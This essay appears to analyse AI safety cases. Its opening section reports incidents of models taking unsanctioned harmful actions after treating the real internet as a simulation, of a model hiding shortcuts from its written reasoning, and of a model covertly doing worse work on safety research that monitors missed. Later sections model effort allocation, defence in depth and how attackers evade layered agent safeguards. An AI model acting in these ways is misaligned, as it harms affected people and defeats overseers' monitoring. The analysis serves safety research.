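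Anthropic changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. When its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Someone grading Anthropic's foresight in July would have looked only for warnings about the network connection, but by September warnings about the models' behaviour mattered just as much.

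A separate test supports the September view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a similar exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain those actions.

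Here Mythos 5 described the real world as a test and behaved badly, whereas AI developers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. A reviewer who had written "the model may not respond to tests as it would to real situations" would have identified the right topic but probably expected the opposite problem.

The harmful behaviour was common in a situation that rarely arose. The incidents disclosed in July came from six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic first searched. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one. After the incidents, Anthropic built a test that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Three runs of that test before release would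 have had about a 99% chance of exposing the problem, but Anthropic had never thought of such a test, which is easier to design in hindsight.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did better on the new test, with a rate of roughly 30%, which is still high. The improvement may not carry over to real use. As Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the developer's tests. Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen did well, but one error can evidently make both a model and a safeguard fail. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the reasoning that the setting was simulated.

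### A training penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the model doesn't learn to leave those signs out, so Google has a policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

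After the error, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts and seen what looked like a great improvement.

Researchers had predicted this effect well. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported an experiment in which penalising a model for its "bad thoughts" taught it to hide its intentions while it kept cheating. That July, researchers from several companies, including Google DeepMind, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training directly on written reasoning could make it less informative. Google's policy shows that it took the danger seriously. Foresight about the claim that written reasoning stays informative therefore meets the lowest grade, the third for the mechanism, and at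 least part of the fourth.

The assumption that training followed the policy turned out to be wrong. No earlier Google document appears to warn that an error in the training software could make it false, so the assumption gets no grade.

Google could have found the warning in Anthropic's publications. On 31 August, six weeks before Google's disclosure, Anthropic reported that several misconfigurations had caused it to accidentally train on the written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, has a section on the same kind of mistake. Google may have made and discovered its own error before then, so we can't conclude that it ignored a warning. But a competitor's list of mistakes is a good place to look for the weak part of one's own safety case, just as the owners of Three Mile Island could have learned from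 the near miss at Davis-Besse.

### Poor work that the monitors missed

OpenAI's staff noticed that their model GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they gave it safety research. They tested this by presenting matched coding tasks as either safety research or research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, that it grew during reinforcement learning, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

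Some of these doubts were reasonable. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for tasks such as teaching a model to evade monitors. The problem for a safety case is that the model did worse work without saying so. This contradicts the assumptions that a model's results show what it can do and that monitors will notice if it holds back.

Sandbagging was one of the dangers AI developers had discussed most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed it as a research category, a risk the company would study but did not yet track with formal thresholds. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for not ruling it out. In the August report, Anthropic made a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging" (poor work spread over many tasks) and argued that catastrophic harm from it was likely to be mitigated.

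OpenAI therefore earned the lowest grade but not the second, because it had put sandbagging in the less urgent of its two groups of risks. It got the mechanism only partly right, since most of the discussion had concerned models that hide a dangerous ability in a test, rather than models that do worse at work they have doubts about. OpenAI had also acted by putting monitors in place, but staff who noticed odd behaviour did more to expose the problem.

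Monitors struggled because the model failed most of the items in both versions, so one more failure on a safety task would have looked ordinary. A team would need about 500 independent graded items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16%. It would also have to suspect that the purpose of the task made a difference, or it would have no reason to compare the two versions.

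### Which failures become public

In several of these disclosures, the developer was running a system that differed from the one in its safety reasoning. Anthropic's tests had an internet connection they were not supposed to have, and Google's training included a penalty that its policy ruled out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a third example, a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous content. The safety case for the coding assistant also assumes that the developer has set up the system as the documents describe, but none of its five links states this plainly.

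It is probably reasonable to bet that the next failure will also be a configuration error. That would fit studies of formally verified software, which found most bugs at the boundary of the verified part. But configuration errors may also be the failures that developers find and publish most readily, because they leave traces in logs, have a clear fix, and are less embarrassing than admitting that nobody understands why a model behaves as it does. Developers may be badly wrong about a model's goals without having discovered it yet.

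The number of incidents Anthropic found in its own records depended on how thoroughly it searched. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, and it found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. This is much more informative than a few anecdotes from a company, because it gives some idea of how rare such incidents were. To compare developers, we would need equally thorough searches from the others.

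Outside reviewers can't always publish the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it state its main conclusions freely but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't judge for themselves whether METR identified the right weak points.

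None of the incidents tested a complete safety case. Anthropic's models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its public products, and the company later found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. Google described a single training run, and OpenAI described research tasks inside the company. None of the incidents led to a catastrophe, so Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low could still be correct even though some of its assumptions were wrong. Anthropic's August report can't count as a prediction of the internet incidents, because the company published it two weeks after disclosing the first three.

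Even a simple count of how many of the three developers had listed the assumption that failed depends on which assumption we blame afterwards. If we blame the sealed environment for Anthropic and the assumption that training followed its policy for Google, only OpenAI had listed the right one. If we instead choose the models' behaviour for Anthropic and the danger of penalising reasoning for Google, all three had. Supporters and critics of these companies can pick whichever version suits them, and the same will be true after the next incident unless developers publish dated lists of their assumptions beforehand.

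## How to divide effort when the weakest link is unknown

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did not rank its weak parts. A developer without such a ranking still has to decide how much work to do on each part before release. A simple model can show when a guess about the weakest link is good enough to act on, and how much work a better guess would justify.

### The basic rule

Suppose each unit of hardening, perhaps a month of one engineer's time, halves the chance that a link will fail. After x units, a link with an initial risk of v has a risk of v × 2⁻ˣ. A risk of 8%, for example, falls to 4% after one unit, 2% after two and 1% after three.

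The safety case fails if any link fails, so the total risk is roughly the sum of the links' remaining risks. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two links fail together. For independent risks of 5%, 2% and 1%, the sum is 8% and the exact figure is 7.8%.

The next unit of effort does the most good on the link with the most remaining risk. A unit removes four percentage points from a link at 8% but only one from a link at 2%. The team should therefore work on the riskiest link until its risk matches that of the next one, then work on both until they match the third, and so on. When the effort runs out, all the links the team worked on will have the same remaining risk, and the others will have started at or below that level.

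If there are n links and each gets some of a total of B units, the shared level of remaining risk, r, follows from multiplying the links' remaining risks together:

rⁿ = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ × 2⁻ᴮ

Each link then gets log₂(v ÷ r) units, which is the number of halvings it takes to bring that link down to r.

A team that is unsure of a link's risk can average the possible values, weighting each by how likely it thinks that value is. If it has no idea which link is weak, every link has the same average, so an even split of effort is best.

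An even split of effort depends on how a team divides the argument into links. If the developer of the coding assistant splits the link about safeguards into three, the safeguards will get three-sevenths of the effort instead of a fifth, even though nobody has learned anything new about them. Before splitting its effort evenly, a team should check that a failure in any link would surprise it about equally.

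### Five links and ten units of effort

The figures in this example are made up. One of the five links in the coding assistant's safety case has a 20% chance of failing, and the other four have a 2% chance each. The developer has ten units of effort to divide among them and knows that one link is weak, but not which one.

| How the developer splits its effort | Total remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Two units on each link | 7.0% |
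| All ten on the weak link | 8.0% |
| All ten on a wrong link | 26.0% |
| 4.66 on the weak link and 1.34 on each of the others | 4.0% |
| 4.66 on a wrong link and 1.34 on each of the others | 10.4% |

Putting all the effort into the weakest link is worse than splitting it evenly, even when the developer has identified that link correctly. The weakest link becomes almost perfectly safe, but the other four still have a combined risk of 8%.

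The best split for a developer who knows the weak link leaves a risk of 4.0%, but the same split aimed at a wrong link leaves 10.4%. On average, it beats an even split only if the developer picks the right link more than about 53% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The hit rates of about 60% from the hospital studies don't show that analysts can exceed 53%, because they measure how often a failure appeared anywhere on a long list, not how often a team named the single weakest link.

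A developer that is only fairly confident about which link is weakest can shift less of its effort toward that link. Suppose it is 60% sure that the tests are the weak link. Their average risk is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%, or 12.8%. Each of the other links has a 10% chance of being the weak one, so its average risk is 3.8%. Applying the basic rule to these averages gives 3.40 units to the tests and 1.65 to each other link, which leaves an average total risk of 6.1%.

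| Chance that the suspected link is the weak one | Units on that link | Units on each other link | Average remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no information) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.0% |
| 30% | 2.42 | 1.90 | 6.9% |
| 60% | 3.40 | 1.65 | 6.1% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 1.50 | 5.1% |
| 100% | 4.66 | 1.34 | 4.0% |

In this model, any real information about which part is weakest justifies shifting some effort toward the parts more likely to fail. But a developer whose guesses are only a little better than chance gains almost nothing from them, and one that treats a guess with a 30% chance of being right as certain does much worse than if it had split its effort evenly.

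The developer can divide its effort well without an accurate estimate of the risk. If it has picked the right link but believes the risk is 40% when it is really 20%, it will put slightly too much effort there and end up with a total risk of 4.1% instead of 4.0%. If it has underestimated every link's risk by the same factor, the best split doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratios between the risks. The underestimates that Benjamin and colleagues found in spaceflight would therefore matter a great deal in deciding whether to launch, but they wouldn't necessarily mislead someone deciding what to work on first.

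### Finding the weak link before hardening it

The developer could also spend some of its effort finding out which link is weak. If a test certain to identify the weak link took two of the ten units, the developer could use the other eight for hardening and reduce the total risk to 5.2%, compared with 7.0% if it split all ten evenly without testing. If the test took about 4.1 units, hardening with the remaining 5.9 would leave the risk at 7.0%, so the test would no longer be worth doing.

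A developer that was already 60% sure should pay at most about 3.1 units for the same test, and one that was 80% sure at most 1.9. The value also depends on how unequal the links are. If the weak link had a risk of 6% instead of 20%, finding it would be worth only about 0.8 of a unit. When every link gets some effort, we can work out the value of a perfect test, for a developer with no other information, as follows:

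Value in units = number of links × log₂(ordinary average of the risks ÷ their geometric average)

The geometric average is the nth root of the product of the n risks. If all the risks are equal, the two averages are the same and the test is worth nothing.

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula, so 4.1 units is a large share of ten units but a small share of 100. With a budget of only three units, the formula no longer applies, because a developer that knew the weak link would put everything there. A perfect test would then be worth about 2.1 units, or more than two-thirds of the budget. Small teams therefore have the most to lose, relative to their budgets, by spreading their work thinly, although they may think they can't spare the effort to look for the weak link first.

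Real tests are sometimes wrong, and their value falls quickly as their error rate rises. To a developer with no other information, a test that identifies the right link 80% of the time is worth about 2.2 units, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth only 1.0. A test can also identify the wrong link because people searched that link most thoroughly, as may have happened in some of the telephone software projects.

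### Unequal costs and diminishing returns

Some links are harder to improve than others. If one link needs three times as much effort as the others for each halving of its risk, the best split leaves it with three times as much risk as each of the others. If this is the weak link in the example and the developer knows it, the best split is 7.26 units on the weak link and 0.68 on each of the others. This leaves a risk of 3.7% in the weak link and 1.2% in each of the others, for a total of 8.7%, compared with 14.6% under an even split. The weak link gets even more of the effort than before, but it is still the riskiest at the end. A reviewer who finds that one link is riskier than the others therefore can't conclude from this alone that the developer neglected it.

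Each further unit of effort may also remove a smaller share of the remaining risk. Suppose the first unit halves a link's risk, the second removes a third of what is left, the third a quarter, and so on. An even split now leaves a total risk of 9.3%. The best informed split leaves 6.8% if the developer picks the right link and 12.7% if it picks a wrong one, so its guess has to be right about 58% of the time, instead of 53%, to beat an even split. A perfect test is still worth about four units of effort. The advice is much the same, which is reassuring because nobody knows how quickly the returns on safety work diminish.

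Splitting effort evenly makes sense only when small amounts of work on a link are useful. Suppose a team has to put three units into a link before it achieves anything, perhaps because it must first build a realistic test environment. Two units on each link are then wasted, and the total risk stays at 28%. A developer with no information about which link is weakest would do best to choose two links at random and put five units into each, which lowers the total risk to an average of 19.6%.

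Some risk may be impossible to remove by hardening. A likely example is the risk that the list of threats is incomplete, because a team can keep searching without knowing what it has missed. If hardening couldn't remove half of a 20% risk, no amount of effort on the five links could bring the total below 10%. To reduce it further, the developer would have to limit the release or add backup safeguards that don't depend on the list.

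### Measures of importance

Reliability engineers have several standard measures of how much a component matters to a system. Four common ones give very different impressions of the example before any hardening, assuming the links fail independently.

| Measure | Meaning for a chain of links | Weak link | Each other link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Chance that all the other links hold, so that this one decides the outcome | 0.92 | 0.75 |
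| Criticality importance | Chance that only this link failed, given that the conclusion failed | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Risk achievement worth | How many times higher the total risk would be if this link were certain to fail | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Risk reduction worth | Current total risk divided by the total risk if this link were perfect | 3.4 | 1.06 |

Every link in a safety case has the same risk achievement worth, because the failure of any one defeats the conclusion. NASA's managers viewed the shuttle's Criticality 1 items in much the same way. The measure helps a team decide which parts it must never allow to fail, but it can't help the team choose between links.

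Criticality importance is the best guide to which link to harden when each unit of effort halves a link's risk, because it is then exactly proportional to the reduction in total risk from the next small amount of effort. If some links take more effort to improve than others, the team can divide each link's score by the effort needed to halve its risk.

The scores change as the work proceeds. After about 3.3 units of effort, the weak link's risk has fallen to 2% and the link is no more important than the others. A team that ranks its links once and follows the ranking for a year will probably put too much effort into the top one. The scores also depend on the failure probabilities people supply, so a developer who gives every link the same probability will get the same score for every link.

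### Which doubts to investigate first

A safety team usually works from a list of specific doubts, called defeaters, rather than a set of failure probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order for investigating them. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, the method that DeepMind's outside reviewers later applied. This method requires a team to resolve every defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt before the case is complete, but the order affects how soon the team finds a fatal problem and how much work it has to redo.

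Barrett and colleagues would begin with defeaters that challenge the reasoning itself, since good evidence is of little use if it doesn't support the conclusion. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes could make earlier tests obsolete. The team then scores the rest:

Score = (probability that the doubt is correct + impact) ÷ effort

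Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the doubt turned out to be wrong. The team can also weight each of the three inputs.

Their example is a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. One doubt is that attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. With a hypothetical probability of 0.75, impact of 0.08 and effort of 0.6, this doubt scores 1.38. The other doubt is that managers under pressure to keep the system online might ignore the shutdown procedure. With a probability of 0.65, impact of 0.03 and effort of 0.8, also hypothetical, it scores 0.85, so the team should investigate detection first.

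Adding probability to impact is hard to justify. A doubt that was 90% likely to be correct but had no effect on the main claim would score 1.8 at an effort of 0.5, and the team would investigate it before either of the others. Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to check how much the result depends on the weights.

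With equal weights, the score is close to probability divided by effort, which is a good rule for a chain of links. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) describes an older result about testing a system that fails if any one component has failed. Finding out whether the system has failed takes the least effort, on average, if you test components in order of probability of failure divided by testing effort, from highest to lowest, and stop at the first failure. Doubts about a safety case can be ranked the same way. Impact can be left out if every doubt concerns a link whose failure would defeat the conclusion, but it matters for claims with several independent lines of support, such as Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment.

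Suppose the developer of the coding assistant is considering three checks. Testing long runs would take four units of effort and has a 20% chance of finding a fatal problem, for a ratio of 20. Another round of attacks on the filters would take one unit and has a 2% chance, for a ratio of 50. Checking whether all traffic reaches the filters would take 0.2 of a unit and also has a 2% chance, for a ratio of 10. The traffic check should come first because it takes so little effort, even though it will probably find nothing. The long runs come next and the attacks on the filters last.

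This rule and the score assume that the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that one test may settle two doubts, and that fixing one problem may make another irrelevant. When one test would settle two doubts, a team can treat them as a single item and add their probabilities. Barrett and colleagues also suggest bringing forward work that needs scarce experts or equipment when these are available.

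Estimating the inputs may be harder than choosing the order. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used language models in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of combining experts' estimates. They also found that confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. The detection claim depends on seven components, each of which needs about 99.3% confidence for the claim to reach 95%. Multiplying invented confidence levels of 60% to 90% for the components gives about 17% for the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts, gives zero. Calculating confidence this way penalises thorough developers, because every claim they add to the argument lowers the result.

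Barrett and his co-authors conclude that such probabilities are more useful for comparisons and "what if" exercises than as a measure of absolute confidence. Deciding how to split effort is such a comparison, so rough estimates may be good enough for it, even though nobody should use them to decide whether to release a model.

### Attackers who look for the weakest link

So far, each link has had a fixed probability of failing, but a criminal who wants to misuse a coding assistant will look for the easiest way in. Azaiez and Bier model an attacker who knows the defences and attacks the components one at a time until one fails or none are left. In their model, spending money to defend a component makes it more expensive to attack but doesn't change the attack's chance of success. The defender tries to maximise the attacker's expected cost, hoping to make the attack unaffordable.

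Suppose that attacking component A takes 20 units of effort, attacking component B takes 30, and each attack works half the time. The attacker starts with A and attacks B only if A holds, so the attacker's expected effort is 20 + ½ × 30, or 35. The defender has ten units of effort, each of which makes one of the attacks take one more unit. Putting all ten into A raises the attacker's expected effort to 45, while putting them into B raises it only to 40, because the attacker always attacks A but attacks B only half the time. Once the defender has put ten units into A, both attacks take 30. If the defender then gets another ten units, it should put five into each component, which raises the attacker's expected effort to 52.5. Putting all ten into A would raise it only to 50, because the attacker would start with B.

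Azaiez and Bier show that this works for any number of components in series if defence is equally cost-effective for all of them. The defender should protect the component most attractive to an attacker until it is only as attractive as the next, and then keep the two equally attractive. (Later work found errors in some of their results for systems that combine links with backups, but the result for a simple series doesn't depend on them.) This resembles the rule for accidental failures, except that the defender equalises attractiveness instead of remaining risk.

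If some components take far fewer resources to defend than others, it may be better to start with those. But Azaiez and Bier add an exception. When an attacker can attack only one target, it may be pointless to defend anything except the most attractive component. In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) also find that the best defence depends on the adversary's goals and constraints and on the system's structure.

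Raising the cost of an attack does little good when attacks are almost free, as Azaiez and Bier acknowledge for some computer attacks. Someone who types requests into a coding assistant spends very little on each attempt. For this kind of misuse, a more realistic assumption is that defence lowers an attack's chance of success, as hardening does in the five-link example.

Suppose the percentages in that example are an attacker's chances of success through each link. An attacker with time to try every link has a total chance close to the sum, so the earlier results still hold. An attacker who knows the chances but gets only one attempt will choose the weakest link, so only the highest remaining risk matters. Knowing the weakest link is then much more valuable to the developer. An even split leaves a risk of 5.0%, while the best informed split leaves 0.8% if the developer picks the right link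 and 7.9% if it picks a wrong one. The informed split is better if the developer's guess is right more than about 41% of the time, compared with 53% before. The developer could now use up to eight of the ten units on a perfect test, because putting the other two into the weak link would still match the even split.

Concentrating the defence on the most valuable target can fail badly. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a data centre with a web server and a more valuable database behind it, and measures the attacker's return as gain per unit of cost. If the defender spends everything on the database, the attacker can take over the web server at no cost. If the defender spends everything on the web server, the attacker's return is five times as high as under the best plan, which is to spend half the budget on each.

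Defending one place can also send attackers elsewhere. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) finds that a defender may therefore do best to leave some location undefended. For example, if criminals can use the assistant either to deface websites or to shut down hospitals, making the first harder could push some of them towards the second. A team dividing its effort should then consider how much harm each failure would cause as well as how likely it is.

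### Waiting to see what breaks

British banks have seen attackers move this way. When they introduced chip cards and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as expected. But criminals began to use cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the card present rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then issued card readers that check PINs for online transactions. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that a defender who expects this pattern may be right to hold some money back.

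In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and has a rough idea of how much each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and carries out the cheapest attack that is still open, if it is profitable. Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must choose every defence at the start with one who can add more after seeing an attack.

| Uncertainty about the attacker's costs | Defences if there is only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
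|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who has only one chance to buy defences buys an extra one to be safe when uncertainty is low, but gives up when uncertainty is high because it would probably spend its money in the wrong places. A defender who can wait always protects something at the start, then learns from attacks which other defences are worth buying. At an uncertainty of one, the defender who can wait suffers more attacks but earns a 53% return on its security spending, compared with 31% for the defender who has only one chance.

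Makers of uncrewed rockets similarly used early launches to find out what needed fixing. Waiting for a launch to expose faults would have been much harder to defend for the space shuttle, which carried a crew.

The size of the loss also makes waiting reasonable in Böhme and Moore's model. The asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack causes a $25,000 loss, so losing the full value would take 40 attacks. Barth and colleagues studied a defender who starts with no defences and gradually moves its budget towards whatever attackers have used. Over enough rounds, this defender does almost as well as the best fixed plan drawn up with complete knowledge of the system, provided that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget freely. The closer the defender has to come to that plan's performance, the more attacks it has to survive.

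Suppose the developer of the coding assistant keeps all ten units of effort in reserve until something fails. Its total risk starts at 28%, instead of the 7% it could have reached by splitting the effort evenly. If the first failure is a minor misuse, the developer learns which link is weak and still has all ten units to repair it. If the first failure is an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, the developer learns this too late to prevent the harm. It could use the lesson only against later attacks, and it might not be allowed to keep operating.

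Moving the budget may also be difficult. A developer can reassign engineers from filters to monitoring within days, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Böhme and Moore found that when defences require a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should build more of them at the start.

Böhme and Moore point out that their model also counts only the defender's own losses. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a coding assistant would bear most of the damage, so waiting could be profitable for the developer but bad for everyone else.

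A developer can use different approaches for different parts of its safety case. It could reasonably wait to see which harmless but forbidden requests get past the filters, and fix those gaps as they appear. But it has to find weaknesses that could be catastrophic without waiting for them to cause a failure. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to security work done before a product's release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about the product's weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. A red team that breaks into a test copy of the assistant can show the developer where a link is weak without harming anyone, as long as the copy is cut off from the internet.

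## Safeguards that work without knowing the weakest link

Besides strengthening the links, a developer can add a second safeguard that prevents the harm no matter which link in the original argument fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. For example, the developer of the coding assistant could sell only to companies whose identity it has checked. Few criminals would then have access to the assistant, whether the mistake was in the list of threats, the tests or the filters.

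Suppose these customer checks take five of the developer's ten units of effort and prevent a serious attack nine times out of ten when the argument fails. Spreading the other five units evenly over the links halves the argument's risk from 28% to 14%, and the checks reduce this to 1.4%. Spreading all ten units over the links would have left a risk of 7.0%, and even a developer who knew the weak link could have reduced it to no less than 4.0%. In this example, the checks are a better use of five units than spreading them over the links if they prevent an attack in more than half of the cases where the argument fails.

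But the backup may fail for the same reason as the argument. A criminal who steals an approved customer's account gets past the identity check, and perhaps also past filters that are less strict with trusted customers. If a fifth of the argument's failures also defeat the customer checks, and the checks stop nine-tenths of the rest, the total risk is 3.9%. That is about as low as the best possible hardening would achieve, and the developer doesn't need to know which link is weak.

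### How shared causes add up

Two layers of defence that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if they are independent. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that breaks both. That cause strikes 2% of the time. Each layer also fails 8% of the time for reasons of its own, and these failures coincide about 0.64% of the time, so the total is about 2.6%. If p is the chance that a layer fails and s is the share of its failures with a common cause, then:

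Chance that both fail ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One-fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps, and improving the layers separately doesn't help much either. If a common cause accounts for a fifth of the failures in two layers, halving each layer's other failures lowers the risk that both fail from 2.6% to 2.2%, while halving the common-cause failures lowers it to 1.6%.

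A common cause can be a single event, such as a power cut that disables both the alarms and the cameras in a building. Layers can also fail together because the same cases are hard for both. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), a central idea in research on software reliability is that separate teams tend to find the same test cases difficult. Suppose two filters each miss 55% of the requests in a difficult tenth of the traffic and 5% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 3.3% of all requests will get past both filters, more than three times the 1% that the overall rates would imply if all misses were independent.

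### Programs written separately

Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each result. If the versions failed independently, a majority would rarely be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions do fail independently, using programs written by 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

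The researchers then ran each program on the same million cases. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Using students from two universities didn't prevent this. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, and that voting might still be useful even if it was less reliable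 than the theory predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

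Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the single programs' failures, and voting is good at correcting an error that only one program makes, but it can't correct one that most of the voters share. Many of the programs computed the wrong kind of circle around three points, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

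Using different models gives more protection than asking one model several times, according to Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. On 224 programming problems, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The advantage of mixing models may shrink. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

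### Layers that work in different ways

A bigger difference between layers seems to help more. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that the safeguards should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. So when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

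Yang also paired a judge with a list of fixed rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, more than either judge. The pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Rules and language models apparently tend to miss different actions.

A layer's own accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much it added to the whole system. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, which a developer measuring only that layer would have counted as progress. But the new rules caught nothing that the old rules and three judges combined would have missed.

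However, nobody was trying to defeat these safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, then look for wording that also fools the judge. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one set of cases they weren't written for. Rules and judges fail nearly independently, which is a good reason to combine them, but a developer shouldn't multiply their miss rates to estimate the risk from a determined attacker.

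Multiplying the layers' failure rates is also hard to justify when failures have to be extremely rare. Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. To confirm a rate that low directly with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for life-critical software, and that the subjective arguments for it aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

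### Choosing checks that cover each other's gaps

Radiotherapy clinics use many overlapping checks to catch mistakes before they harm a patient. *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, by Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, used incident reports to work out which checks to combine. Two clinics had recorded 4,407 incidents between 2007 and 2010, none of which harmed anyone. The researchers took the 292 that could have been most serious and 30 of the less serious ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each.

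The best single check, a physicist's review of the treatment plan, could have detected 63%, and each of the others less than half. But a combination of seven checks could have detected 97%, and adding more did not improve on that. Some common checks, including a widely used test of the radiation dose before treatment, added little to the others.

A safety team can use the same method on a list of past failures or red-team findings. Suppose check A would catch 60 of 100 known problems, check B would catch 50 and check C only 30. If A already catches 45 of the problems B catches, adding B catches five more. If A catches only ten of the problems C catches, adding C catches 20 more. The team should choose C as its second check, although C catches the fewest problems on its own. The team doesn't have to predict which problem will come next, as long as future problems resemble past ones.

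The 97% is probably too optimistic for a clinic's daily work, because it is the share of incidents that the checks could have detected, and people miss things. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* cites an analysis of incident reports in which physicists' reviews caught only 38% of the errors that reached them. The reports also contain only errors that somebody noticed, so an error invisible to every check would probably not be among them. Ford and colleagues say that a larger database should confirm the results.

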